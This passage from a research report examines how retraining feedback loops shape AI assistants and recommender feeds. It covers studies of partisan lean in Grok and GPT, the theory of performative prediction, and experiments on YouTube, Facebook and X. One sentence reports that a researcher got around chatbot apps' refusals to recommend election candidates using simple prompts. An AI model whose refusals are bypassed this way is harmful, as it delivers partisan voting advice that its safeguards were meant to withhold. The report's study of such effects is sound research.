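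Assistants from different developers can agree with one another and still be politically slanted. Stanford's business school describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the newspaper's test found a leftward lean in every assistant, including Grok. The companies promise balance in their rules, so a shared slant probably comes more from similar training text and raters than from a shared agenda. In the model's terms, the suppliers could have reached a consensus without choosing it.

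Users may not reward a partisan assistant either. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a newsletter article by one of the study's authors, suggests that Democrats, Republicans and independents did not want an assistant that kept them in an echo chamber. If people behave as they say, a developer who pursued a political agenda would lose users. But what people click on can conflict with what they say they want, as it does with news.

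### Grok as the divergent supplier

Grok is the clearest candidate for an assistant whose supplier favours a particular viewpoint. Fox News reports that Musk and X promoted version 4.20 as the least "politically correct" platform, and that Musk and other users publicized its "non woke" answers alongside those of rival assistants.

Grok's politics did not always match that ambition. According to Free Systems, Americans judged Grok the most left-wing on contentious questions among the major models available by late summer 2025. An owner can therefore fail to get the slant it wants, or get it only after much work, whereas parties in the voting model choose their policy exactly and at once. For a model developer, a long period of agreement might just be the time its engineers need to change the model.

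By autumn 2026, two studies had found that Grok differed from its rivals. Before Sweden's parliamentary election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared the texts with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The researchers note that Musk has said he wants the model to be closer to his own outlook.

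The other study, by the research studio Convovo, asked two models to name one candidate in each of 479 American races, three times per race. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the counts. GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat in 1,082 of the 1,111 answers in which it chose a major-party candidate, or 97%. Grok 4.7 named a Republican in 952 of 1,038 such answers, or 92%. Each model gave 1,437 answers, many of them refusals, so GPT-6.1 Sol named a Democrat in about 75% of all its answers and Grok 4.7 named a Republican in about 66%.

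Few users would have received these recommendations, because the researchers used the API and told the models not to hedge, while the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* quotes OpenAI making this point, but also reports that Tapan Parikh, who led the study, could get around the apps' refusals with simple prompts. Forcing a choice between two parties also exaggerates differences, because a model that leans slightly one way in every race will look as partisan as one that leans heavily.

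Grok's lean largely disappeared when the researchers turned off web search. In a sample of 30 races, Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked a Democrat in the other three, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, which cites TechCrunch. GPT still picked Democrats in 24. 林 reports that in the larger run without search, which also listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused to choose all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races.

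Parikh thinks GPT's preference lies in its parameters, while Grok's depends mostly on what it searches for and reads. With search on, Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. But *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok often relied on the *New York Times* for questions about Senate races, so its sources may vary a good deal with the question. Each API request to Grok also included about 1,240 tokens (small units of text) that Parikh's team could not see or remove, and these may contain instructions that affect its choices.

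A company can change an assistant's sources or instructions overnight without learning anything from its users, which is a problem for any explanation based on retraining. If that is how Grok came to differ, the ratings in its training data and the age of those ratings explain little of the difference.

Even so, Grok is evidence that developers can diverge. Its owner has said publicly what he wants, and in these tests Grok differs from the other models in roughly that direction, so it is plausible that at least two developers have opposed aims. This does not show that Grok left a consensus because users had forgotten what a partisan assistant was like. Even the size of the change is uncertain, because the 2025 and 2026 studies used different questions and measures.

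### Commercial reasons to stay apart

Companies with the same commercial aims can also diverge. Suppose 70% of users prefer a soothing assistant and 30% prefer a blunt one, and four companies all offer a soothing one, with a quarter of the users each. If one company switches to a blunt assistant, it gets the whole 30%, and the other three have about 23% each. A second company that switched would share the users who prefer bluntness and get only 15%, so one company stays blunt and three stay soothing.

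The division in this example lasts because users differ, not because anyone has an agenda or forgets anything. With only two companies, each starts with half the users, and neither would give that up for 30%. The number of competitors can therefore matter as much as their motives. Customization weakens the incentive to serve only one group. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let people adjust ChatGPT's tone, and an assistant that can be blunt or soothing on request can serve both groups. It also keeps generating data on both styles if enough people use the settings.

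Companies also plan further ahead than the parties in the basic model, which look only to the next election. Levy and Razin suggest that a more patient party R might offer r even while voters favour l, since an occasional win could change what voters believe later. A wealthy owner could likewise accept years of losing users to try to change what people expect from an assistant. Patient rivals could instead collude to avoid a damaging contest, a case Levy and Razin leave for future research.

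How Grok changes over the next few years could help distinguish these explanations. If it is serving a minority with different tastes, it should keep its slant as long as that minority stays. A patient owner might keep the slant even while losing users. In the forgetting model, users would try both kinds of assistant, most would come to prefer one, and the losing supplier would then copy its rival until users forgot the comparison again.

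## When repeated retraining settles, runs away or oscillates

A system can oscillate without a rival and without forgetting anything useful. Suppose a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear tomorrow. Drivers see the prediction, take the road and jam it. The app retrains on the jam and predicts congestion, so drivers stay away and the road is clear. The app then retrains on the clear road, and the jam returns. A feed or an assistant could alternate for the same reason, so a cycle alone would not be evidence of forgetting.

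The app's forecast has a performative effect, meaning that deploying it influences the outcome it predicts. The effect is self-defeating here, but it can also be self-fulfilling, as when a feed predicts that people will watch a video and shows it prominently, which gets more people to watch it.

### Stable points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory of repeated retraining, in which a developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, finds the model that best fits those data and deploys that one next. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's model is a stable point when its predictions match the defaults that occur at the rates the bank sets using those predictions.

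"Stable" describes the model, not the content suppliers offer. Two rival feeds could both be at stable points whether they offer the same content or opposite content.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if performative effects are weak enough. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. Let s measure how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and let γ be the loss's minimum curvature. Retraining reaches a stable point if

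εs/γ < 1,

and the distance still to go shrinks by at least this factor every round. At 0.5, less than 1% of the distance remains after seven rounds. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that no better general rate is possible, because some problems that meet the conditions converge exactly that slowly. When the ratio is 1 or more, the guarantee disappears, although a particular system may still settle.

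The theorem assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. This assumption fails when a feed's users have grown tired of a format or learned to avoid it.

Retraining can also settle at a point where the loss is higher than necessary. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, study a quantity whose average changes by μ and whose spread grows by σ for each unit of the prediction. The loss at the stable point exceeds the lowest achievable loss by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)². If μ and σ are both 0.5, the loss is twice the lowest achievable.

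They also show that if a developer collects the same limited number of new samples every round, the model keeps fluctuating around the stable point and never settles exactly on it. If the performative effect is self-defeating, an estimate that is too high tends to be followed by one that is too low, so a stable but noisy system can appear to cycle.

### Hardt's equation for feedback of any strength

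Perdomo's condition covers only weak performative effects, but a feed's choice of what to show can affect clicks more than the content does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a theory for strong effects. He models the average outcome as αf* + βf. In his example, the outcome is the time a visitor spends watching a video, and f is the platform's prediction of it. The term f* is the part the model does not influence, such as the video's quality, and α is its weight. The feedback strength β is positive if a higher prediction raises watch time and negative if it lowers it. Elsewhere in this report, α is the office rent in the voting model and β is the value of a policy.

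The developer minimizes the squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions, which is a form of regularization. The next prediction is then

f_{t+1} = (αf* + βf_t)/(1 + δ).

Unless it starts at the stable point, this sequence settles if and only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With α and f* both equal to 1 and a first prediction of 0.5, four cases show the possibilities:

| β | δ | First four predictions | What happens |
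|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 1.25, 1.625, 1.813 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.5, 1.6, 2.92, 4.504 | Grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.52, 0.376 | Swings ever more widely around 0.455 |
| −1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.267, 0.453, 0.304 | Swings less and less, and settles at 0.370 |

In the third case, the platform overshoots. Its prediction of 0.5, slightly above the stable point, lowers watch time to 0.4, and the next prediction is too low. Each miss is 1.2 times as large as the one before. The penalty in the fourth case reduces this factor to 0.8, so the predictions settle, but at a different point.

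Growing swings cannot continue forever in practice. In the third case, the prediction falls below zero after thirteen rounds, but watch time cannot be negative. If the platform replaced negative predictions with zero, the predictions would alternate between 0 and 1 from then on. This permanent cycle would occur on a single platform with a one-round memory, without any option ever disappearing from its data.

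It is unclear how many feeds have negative feedback. Hardt describes recommendations as self-fulfilling, which makes β positive, and with positive feedback this equation settles or runs away but never oscillates. A feed could have negative feedback if promoting a video brought in many viewers whom it didn't suit, lowering average watch time, but the navigation app is a more natural example.

### When strong feedback preserves the right ranking

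Hardt's main conclusion is that repeated retraining with a suitable penalty eventually settles on quality, even if a click is 90% due to a video's position and 10% due to its quality. A platform can get the same result by rescaling its predictions to a fixed overall size after every round, since a ranking needs only their relative sizes. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions approach the pattern of f* for any β of zero or more, from every starting pattern except the exact opposite of f*. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, a measure of the angle between the predictions and f* shrinks by at least a tenth each round, so convergence is slow. The proof does not cover negative feedback, which causes overshoot.

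The conclusion also depends on feedback being equally strong for all content. Hardt extends the equation to feedback that varies between items and notes that the stable point then need not follow f*. Suppose explainers have a quality of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while angry commentary has a quality of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.6. Without a penalty, retraining converges smoothly to predictions of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 for explainers and 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2 for commentary, which ranks commentary first despite its lower quality.

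Outside events can also cause cycles. If quality or feedback strength changes on a repeating schedule, and feedback always stays within the stable range, the predictions settle into a repeating pattern. A feed might alternate with the electoral calendar without any internal cause.

### Why the convergence proof does not rule out forgetting

In Hardt's basic model, the developer trains only on the latest round of data, which is the shortest possible memory. Retraining still converges if feedback is in the stable range. This seems to contradict the Levy–Razin model, in which short memory causes the cycle.

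Hardt allows the mix of content to change in any way from round to round, provided that no kind of content vanishes. He also assumes unlimited data, so even a tiny share of commentary is enough to estimate its watch time correctly. In Levy and Razin's model, by contrast, agreement removes one policy from new data completely.

The two models also differ in whether beliefs affect outcomes. In the voting model, policy l delivers 3.5 on average whatever voters think of it, so β is 0 in Hardt's notation. Hardt's equation settles after one round when β is 0, but the voting model still cycles because voters' beliefs determine which policies the parties offer, and therefore which policies voters can observe.

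Hardt's theorem therefore narrows the conditions under which forgetting could cause a cycle, but doesn't refute the forgetting account. In his model, discarding the past does not cause a cycle if the platform keeps at least a little of every kind of content in its data and has enough data to learn from it. This supports the earlier conclusion that a small amount of exploration can prevent a forgetting cycle.

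### What keeping old data does

Old data can slow convergence. In Hardt's example, a developer retrains a language model each round on a mixture of real text and text from the latest model. If 10% of the mixture is real, the model's distance from the real text shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves in about seven rounds.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps all the text from earlier rounds and adds each new round's text, again 10% real, to the pool. The distance then shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. If the initial pool is as large as each later addition, halving the distance takes about 1,500 rounds. Progress is slow because text from early versions of the model stays in the training pool and makes later versions more like the early ones.

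This calculation assumes that real text covers every context in which the model must predict a word, so it leaves out the main benefit of memory in the voting model, which is preserving evidence about things new data no longer covers.

Including data from earlier rounds helps with overshoot. Khorsandi and colleagues trained on the average of the last two rounds of data. Under assumptions related to Perdomo's, this extended the range of guaranteed convergence from a ratio of 1 to about 1.155. They describe the improvement as modest, and averaging more than two rounds did not give a better guarantee.

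Their guarantee covers the worst case, and the benefit can be much larger in a specific system. Suppose the overshooting platform, with β at −1.2 and no penalty, trains equally on the last two rounds, with the same mix of videos in each. After 0.5 and 0.4, its next predictions are 0.46, 0.484 and 0.434, and the swings die out around 0.455 although nothing else has changed. If the platform averages the last K rounds, its predictions settle for any β between −K and 1. A ten-round window would therefore stabilize self-defeating feedback almost ten times as strong as quality. It would not stop runaway growth when β is above 1, because every prediction in the average has the same upward bias.

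So a longer window can end an overshoot completely, while in the Levy–Razin model it only prolongs each period of agreement.

### Several learners that react to one another

Companies that retrain separately can still affect one another's data. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies learners whose predictions all push an outcome in the opposite direction. It compares them to hedge funds, which move prices when they trade on their forecasts. Each learner has an influence λ, and these add up to the collective influence L. Each learner adjusts its model gradually, at a speed set by the learning rate η.

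The learners settle on a stable point if their learning rates are low enough for the given influence. If the influence is large enough for a given learning rate, the system becomes chaotic, whether that influence comes from one dominant learner or from many small learners combined.

Their simulation reduces the problem to one number, the share p of its weight that a learner puts on the first of two features. The stable point is 0.7. Each round, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) falls by

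20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7).

With L at 14 and the learning rate η at 0.05, the multiplier is 15, which is far too large for stability. Starting from 0.2, the next five values are 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. Near the stable point, the swings die out only if the multiplier is below about 9.5, which requires a learning rate below about 0.032 when L is 14. This instability comes from overshoot rather than forgetting, since smaller updates restore stability without any additional data.

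The theorem establishes Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there are uncountably many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. It also implies that repeating paths of every length exist, so the length of a cycle alone cannot rule out this kind of instability. But the theorem does not show how likely a system is to start on such a path. It covers two features, a shared learning rate and one way of updating. It also assumes self-defeating effects, so it has little bearing on feeds whose predictions fulfil themselves.

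*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a more general test for convergence. It uses a table Γ, in which the entry Γ_ij is an upper limit on how far company i's next model can move when company j's model changes by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the table's spectral radius is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which effects eventually grow or shrink each round as they pass between the companies.

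Suppose two assistants each have an effect of 0.3 on their own next version. One affects the other by 0.5, and the other affects it by 0.8. The spectral radius is 0.3 + √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.93, which is below 1, so the pair converges. If both cross-effects are 0.8, the spectral radius rises to 1.1 and convergence is no longer guaranteed, even though each assistant would converge on its own. If only one assistant reacts to the other, the spectral radius stays at 0.3 however strong the reaction is, because the effect never returns to its source.

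When the spectral radius is above 1, the result is much weaker. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct a family of systems in which any learner with access only to its own data keeps making serious errors for some time. With the constant in their proof, this lower bound covers only the first five rounds when the spectral radius is 1.1. They stress that failing the test does not show that a system is unstable. The table records the size of each effect but not its direction, so it also can't be used to tell runaway growth from oscillation.

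The test would be hard to use on real companies because an outsider would need to know how one company's training would have changed if its rival had released a different model. If both assistants became more cautious after the same scandal, for instance, it would look as if one had influenced the other. The theorem also assumes that each company always finds the best model for its current data and that this model shifts smoothly as the data changes. Users who abruptly switch services can break the second assumption.

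### Lenders that forget whom they caught

The closest parallel in machine learning to a forgetting cycle concerns users who switch services in this way. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, model people who choose between services that judge them, such as online lenders. Everyone wants approval, whether or not they deserve it, and each service learns only from the people who use it. They prove that services that train only on the latest round can oscillate forever, and that giving any weight to earlier rounds prevents this, so forgetting causes the oscillation in their model.

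The proof uses five people and two services, which we can think of as loan applicants and lenders. Each applicant has a good or bad score for income and for savings. The two applicants with good scores on both will repay. The other three will default. One of them has only a good income, one has only good savings, and one has neither. The first lender approves anyone with a good income, and the second approves anyone with good savings.

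The applicant with only a good income borrows from the first lender and defaults. When the lender retrains on that round, it finds that the defaulter differed from the borrowers who repaid in savings but not in income, so it switches to judging by savings. The second lender switches from savings to income for the same reason. Each lender now approves the applicant who defaulted on the other's loan. After the next round, both lenders switch back to their original rules, and the cycle repeats forever.

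A lender that remembers both defaulters requires good scores on both measures. More generally, with n users and m services, a system with any memory of earlier rounds stops making mistakes within n × m rounds. In a simulation with data on genuine and forged banknotes, two of five services without memory were still oscillating after the tenth round, while services with memory settled after four rounds. A simulation with 10,000 records from a synthetic bank-fraud dataset settled after the seventh round with memory but kept oscillating without it.

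Very little memory is enough in this model. In the five-person simulation, each round counted a third as much as the one after it, which gives an effective memory of 1.5 rounds. But Shekhtman and Dean assume that some rule classifies everyone correctly and that each service finds a rule that fits every case with a weight above zero. The lender's rule therefore still classifies a defaulter correctly after ten rounds, when the weight of that case has fallen to 1/59,049 of its original value. Real loan data contains defaults that no rule could predict, and a lender using it would probably ignore a case with so little weight.

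They don't analyse a hard cutoff, but anyone can work through the example with one. Suppose each lender remembers only the last five rounds and, as in their simulation, always picks the rule with the smallest weights that fits what it remembers. The lenders catch both defaulters in the first two rounds and then agree on the strict rule for four rounds. In the seventh round, the first default drops out of each lender's memory. One lender goes back to judging by income and the other to judging by savings, and both defaulters return. Two rounds later, the lenders agree on the strict rule again.

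For any K of at least 2, the lenders agree for K − 1 rounds and differ for two. As in the voting model, one extra round of memory adds one round of agreement. The lenders diverge because each still remembers a different defaulter, even though their aims aren't opposed. This suggests that premise 3, which requires suppliers with opposed preferences, may not be necessary for every cycle caused by forgetting.

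The extended example breaks one of Shekhtman and Dean's conditions, that a service keeps its current rule until the data justifies a change. A lender that followed this condition would keep the strict rule even after forgetting why it adopted it, and the defaulters would stay away. For the same reason, a developer who restarts from an old checkpoint would allow this cycle, while one who continues training the latest version might prevent it.

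The model also assumes that users know every service's rule and immediately move to one that will approve them. Spammers who test several platforms may behave like this, but readers of a news feed probably don't. The example shows that forgetting can make retrained systems oscillate, but under conditions that fit fraud better than news.

### Telling overshoot from forgetting

| | Overshoot | Forgetting cycle in the voting model |
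|---|---|---|
| Cause | Users react against the latest prediction | New data stops covering one of the options |
| Suppliers needed | One | Two |
| Timing | Growing swings repeat every two or three rounds | Agreement lasts about as long as the memory window |
| Effect of a longer memory | Smaller swings, which may stop | Longer agreement before the next divergence |
| Effect of a few trials of the missing option | Little | Can prevent the cycle |

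An operator with records of successive models can look for overshoot directly. Hardt shows that three consecutive versions are enough to calculate β in his equation, as long as nothing else changes. In the overshooting example, the first two changes are −0.1 and +0.12, so β is their ratio, −1.2. The next change, −0.144, is again −1.2 times the one before. In a forgetting cycle, what suppliers offer barely changes for many rounds and then changes abruptly, so no constant ratio would fit.

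However, this calculation fails if users' tastes or their reactions to the model change between versions, which is likely on a real platform. It also requires access to the model's predictions, and outsiders usually see only the resulting feed or answers.

Timing is easier to observe but can be misleading. If a platform with a β of −8 averages the last ten rounds, its swings take about eleven rounds each and die out slowly. Random disturbances could keep restarting them, and an observer might mistake them for a forgetting cycle with a ten-round memory. Lengthening the window to twenty rounds would not quickly show which it was, because any remaining swings would also become slower. The observer would have to wait to see whether the swings faded or the platform's suppliers kept returning to full disagreement.

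## Evidence from recommender systems

In simulations, researchers can follow creators and users for as long as they like, but they also choose the rules that govern their behavior. Experiments on real feeds involve actual users and creators, but most last three months or less, and outsiders rarely see the data used to train the feed. Neither kind of study appears to have reported a forgetting cycle, which counts against the hypothesis only to the extent that the studies could have detected one.

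### Models in which interest only grows

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) gave an early account of one-way amplification. As in Khritankov and Pilkevich's later simulation, a user's interest in an item rises when she clicks it and falls when she ignores it. Here, interest is a number μ that changes by a small amount δ each time. The probability of a click is σ(μ), where σ is the logistic function used in reward models. A slightly interested user is therefore more likely to click than not, and each click makes her more interested.

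If the system keeps showing an item of this kind, a user's interest in it moves to one extreme or the other and stays there. The user's own reactions drive this drift, so it doesn't depend on how much history the recommender keeps. Two of the five simulated recommenders learned from all previous clicks. Another chose items at random, which slowed the drift but didn't stop it.

In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 for each item, so for about half the items a click lowers the user's interest, as when she tires of a song. The more she likes such an item, the more often she clicks and the more her interest falls, so it hovers near zero. Jiang and colleagues don't mention this exception and state that interest in every item runs to an extreme. Boredom of this kind prevents the drift, but it produces small random fluctuations, not phases.

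*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) rules out a cycle more directly. Its recommender stores a user's tastes as a list of numbers and adjusts the list a little after each reaction, so older reactions still affect it. Users lean slightly further towards whatever the system already predicts they will like. In this model, the overall strength of the stored tastes grows in every round, so the tastes can never return to an earlier state and the model cannot cycle.

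### When opinions can return

In Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, opinions can move in both directions. The model has 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, and videos whose stances lie on the same scale. After watching a video with stance c, a user with opinion x(t) moves to

x(t+1) = 0.9·[w·c + (1 − w)·x(t)] + 0.1·x(0),

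where x(0) is her initial opinion and w is the fraction of the video she watches. She watches more of a video if it is on her side, and more still if she and the video are both extreme.

The recommender scores each stance in three ways. It calculates how often the user has liked videos with that stance and how much of those videos she has watched, both over her whole history. It also calculates the stance's popularity, which is its share of all users' likes over a memory window of the last K rounds.

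The outcome depended heavily on which stances the videos covered. With only the two extreme stances, opinions moved to opposite ends of the scale. With three to nine stances, one of them, usually close to neutral, tended to go viral, and opinions gathered around it. With eleven or more, most users could find a video close to what they already thought, and their opinions changed little.

Shortening the memory window made users' feeds more alike. With a window of K = 1, the recommender kept showing almost everyone whichever stance got the most likes in the first round. With longer windows, a stance went viral only if the recommender gave more weight to popularity. In the voting model, by contrast, a shorter memory makes agreement end sooner. The results differ because voters remember how well each policy worked, while this recommender counts how many likes each stance received, and a stance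 that is shown more often has more chances to be liked.

Davidson and Ye describe no runs that alternate, but their method could easily have missed a cycle. They ran each setting 50 times and summarized every run by its state after 1,000 rounds. They chose that length because earlier trials had mostly stopped fluctuating by then. In one example run, the recommendations stayed mixed until about round 800, when a single stance took over, leaving only about 200 rounds in which the takeover could have ended.

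The users would not have prevented a cycle, because their opinions can fall as well as rise. If a user who starts at 0.5 sees only videos with a stance of 1, her opinion rises to about 0.95. If the feed then switches to neutral videos, it falls below 0.3 within two rounds. But the model lacks the other parts of the mechanism, since nobody decides which videos to make, every stance remains available forever, and the personal scores never lose old data.

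*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* models people who click on recommendations for a while and then ignore them for a while, which makes their opinions alternate. Clicking pulls a user's opinion towards the recommended content, and ignoring it lets her opinion drift back towards her original view. Suppose her opinion starts at 0, the platform always recommends 1, and each click sets her new opinion to 30% of her original view, 20% of her current one and 50% of the recommendation. Five rounds of clicking move her opinion to 0.62, and five rounds of ignoring return it to about 0.01. Her opinion keeps cycling this way for as long as she keeps to this schedule.

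Her schedule causes this alternation, since neither she nor the platform loses any information. The timing of measurements can also hide the cycle. The paper tracks her opinion at the start of each block of clicking and ignoring, and the values at those points settle down. A researcher who surveyed her only at those points would conclude that her opinion was not changing.

### Creators who follow their audiences

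A forgetting cycle needs suppliers who can change what they offer. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models change in both users and creators. Users move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators move towards users who like their work and away from those who don't. These movements depend only on the current positions of users and creators, so the model contains no record of the past.

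One theoretical paper proves that if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, and no user or creator changes too fast, then from almost any starting point everyone ends up in at most two opposite camps. The paper calls this unavoidable polarization, but its definition allows one camp to be empty, so the theorem also covers universal agreement. Once the system reaches either outcome, it stays there, which rules out repeated alternation between polarization and agreement in the long run.

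The theorem sets no limit on how long the two camps take to form. The proof relies on a sequence of recommendations that leads to the two camps and must occur eventually, because each step has some chance of happening. If each of 100 users has a 1% chance of seeing the creator that the proof requires, the chance that all of them see it in one round is 10⁻²⁰⁰. The camps may form much faster by other routes, but the proof alone can't be used to predict the first few years of a real platform.

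Exploration can prevent a forgetting cycle, but the same policy could encourage another kind of polarization. In this model, giving every creator a chance of being recommended to every user makes lasting camps unavoidable. Restricting each user to her k best-matched creators can preserve more variety. For example, with 20 creators and k = 4, five separate groups can last indefinitely.

Unlike party R in the voting model, the creators never return to an abandoned style, because they have no style of their own and only try to please their audience. The model in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) is a little closer to the voting model, because its creators are permanently drawn towards their initial positions as well as towards the audience. Users are drawn in a similar way, and their friends influence them too.

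One study shows that a recommender that simply gives users the closest match to their opinions leads creators to form clusters. Taking account of a user's friends, and of friends' friends, reduces the clustering but also makes the recommendations less satisfying. The study measures clustering among users with the score (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is a person's average distance from her own group and b is her average distance from the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 1, the score is 0.8, which indicates well-separated groups.

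The suppliers in this model have something like favourites, but its recommender observes users' current opinions directly instead of learning from old clicks, so it has no old data to forget. The recommender in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) also observes current opinions directly. The paper examines when a sensible-looking objective produces unstable opinions. Its objective rewards the recommender for matching content to what people think, and penalizes it for polarization, for moving people away from the views they would otherwise hold, for pushing hard, and for recommending things far from their current views.

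The balance between the reward and the penalties determines whether standard stability guarantees apply. For one user and one topic, if the first two penalties each have a weight of 0.5 and the other two each have a weight of 1, the guarantees hold as long as the reward for matching has a weight below 2. Above 2, the recommendations that score best on the objective can leave opinions unstable. Mariano and Frasca classify five ways such a design can fail, none of which is recurring alternation.

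### A simulation with a sliding window

The shopping and music study by Barlacchi and colleagues comes closest of these simulations to how platforms retrain. They built it from records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, and retrained each recommender every month for two simulated years. Each recommender kept all its data during the first year, then only the most recent twelve months and the original data from before the simulation.

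The recommender began dropping simulated data from training only in the second year, with about twelve retrainings left. In the voting model, agreement lasts as long as the memory window, which here would be a year, so the simulation would have ended at about the time the first agreement broke down. The original data stayed in training throughout, so any comparison in it would have survived. The study did not model suppliers' decisions, so the products and songs could not change in response to what sold.

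The steady narrowing of what each simulated person consumed is also weaker evidence about recommenders than it first appears, because it occurred at every rate of use tested, even among people who never followed a recommendation. When simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites and another 40% from whatever is popular, which may explain much of the narrowing.

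None of these simulations includes both a recommender that can lose a comparison and suppliers with opposing favourites, so the Levy–Razin model would predict their failure to produce a forgetting cycle. They do show that feedback between people and recommenders can have several other outcomes, most of them one-way, and that connecting the two does not usually produce a cycle.

### YouTube experiments and audits

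*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, on whether recommendations change what people think. The researchers built an imitation of YouTube and gave some participants more partisan recommendations than others. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on attitudes.

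This evidence concerns polarization of opinion after one short session, so it is of little use for judging the effects on people who watch such videos for years. It is also less relevant to forgetting cycles than it seems, because those cycles don't require anyone's attitudes to change. Creators could alternate between explainers and angry commentary because a feed had lost and regained its click data, while viewers' politics stayed the same.

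Liu and colleagues also controlled the recommendations, so no commercial system retrained on the participants' clicks and no creator made different videos in response. This let them isolate the effect of recommendations on people, but it also removed the feedback loop that a polarization cycle would need.

An earlier audit of the real YouTube examined exposure by comparing human users with bots that watched videos automatically. On average, the bots that followed recommendations consumed less partisan content than the corresponding users. This suggests that people's own choices accounted for much of their partisan viewing, at least among the users studied. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote the audit, as saying that a person who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than people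 typically watch.

The audit also produced a rare outside estimate of how long YouTube keeps recommending partisan videos after a user loses interest in them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, the suggestions beside the video became moderate after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage changed more slowly. Someone who watches ten videos a day would reach 30 in three days.

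That is short enough for a fast cycle, but the cycle requires a somewhat different kind of forgetting. YouTube could respond to new evidence about what the bots were watching without forgetting anything. The estimate also concerns how YouTube treats one person's history, and the weights of its model may preserve a comparison for much longer.

### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta let academic researchers change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content on Facebook by about a third. Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on both platforms with chronological ones, which changed what people saw and how long they spent there. Neither team found a measurable effect on how polarized people's opinions were or how much they disliked the other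 side.

Experiments on X have found more. Piccardi and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down. Gauthier and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) assigned users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one.

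| Experiment | Participants | Length | Change to the feed | Opinion | Dislike of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook | Three months, 2020 | A third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | Three months, 2020 | Chronological order | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
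| Gauthier and colleagues | About 5,000 on X | Seven weeks, 2023 | Algorithm switched on or off | Some views moved right when users switched it on | No significant effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Ten days, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | Not the main outcome | About two points on a 100-point scale |

Piccardi and colleagues found a small effect, but it appeared within ten days and went in the expected direction both when people saw more hostile posts and when they saw fewer. So a feed can quickly raise or lower at least one of the four things people call polarization. Users' feelings could therefore follow a cycle in what suppliers offer, if one existed.

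Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on moved some opinions towards conservative positions, for instance on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but turning it off did not move them back. This is probably because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following in the chronological feed.

When engineers discard old clicks, they keep users' lists of followed accounts. Those lists can keep a style of content in people's feeds long after the ranking has stopped promoting it, and people's reactions to that content then enter the new training data. If this is common, it weakens premise 2, that agreement among suppliers removes the comparison. It would matter less if the followed accounts changed their style to suit the ranking.

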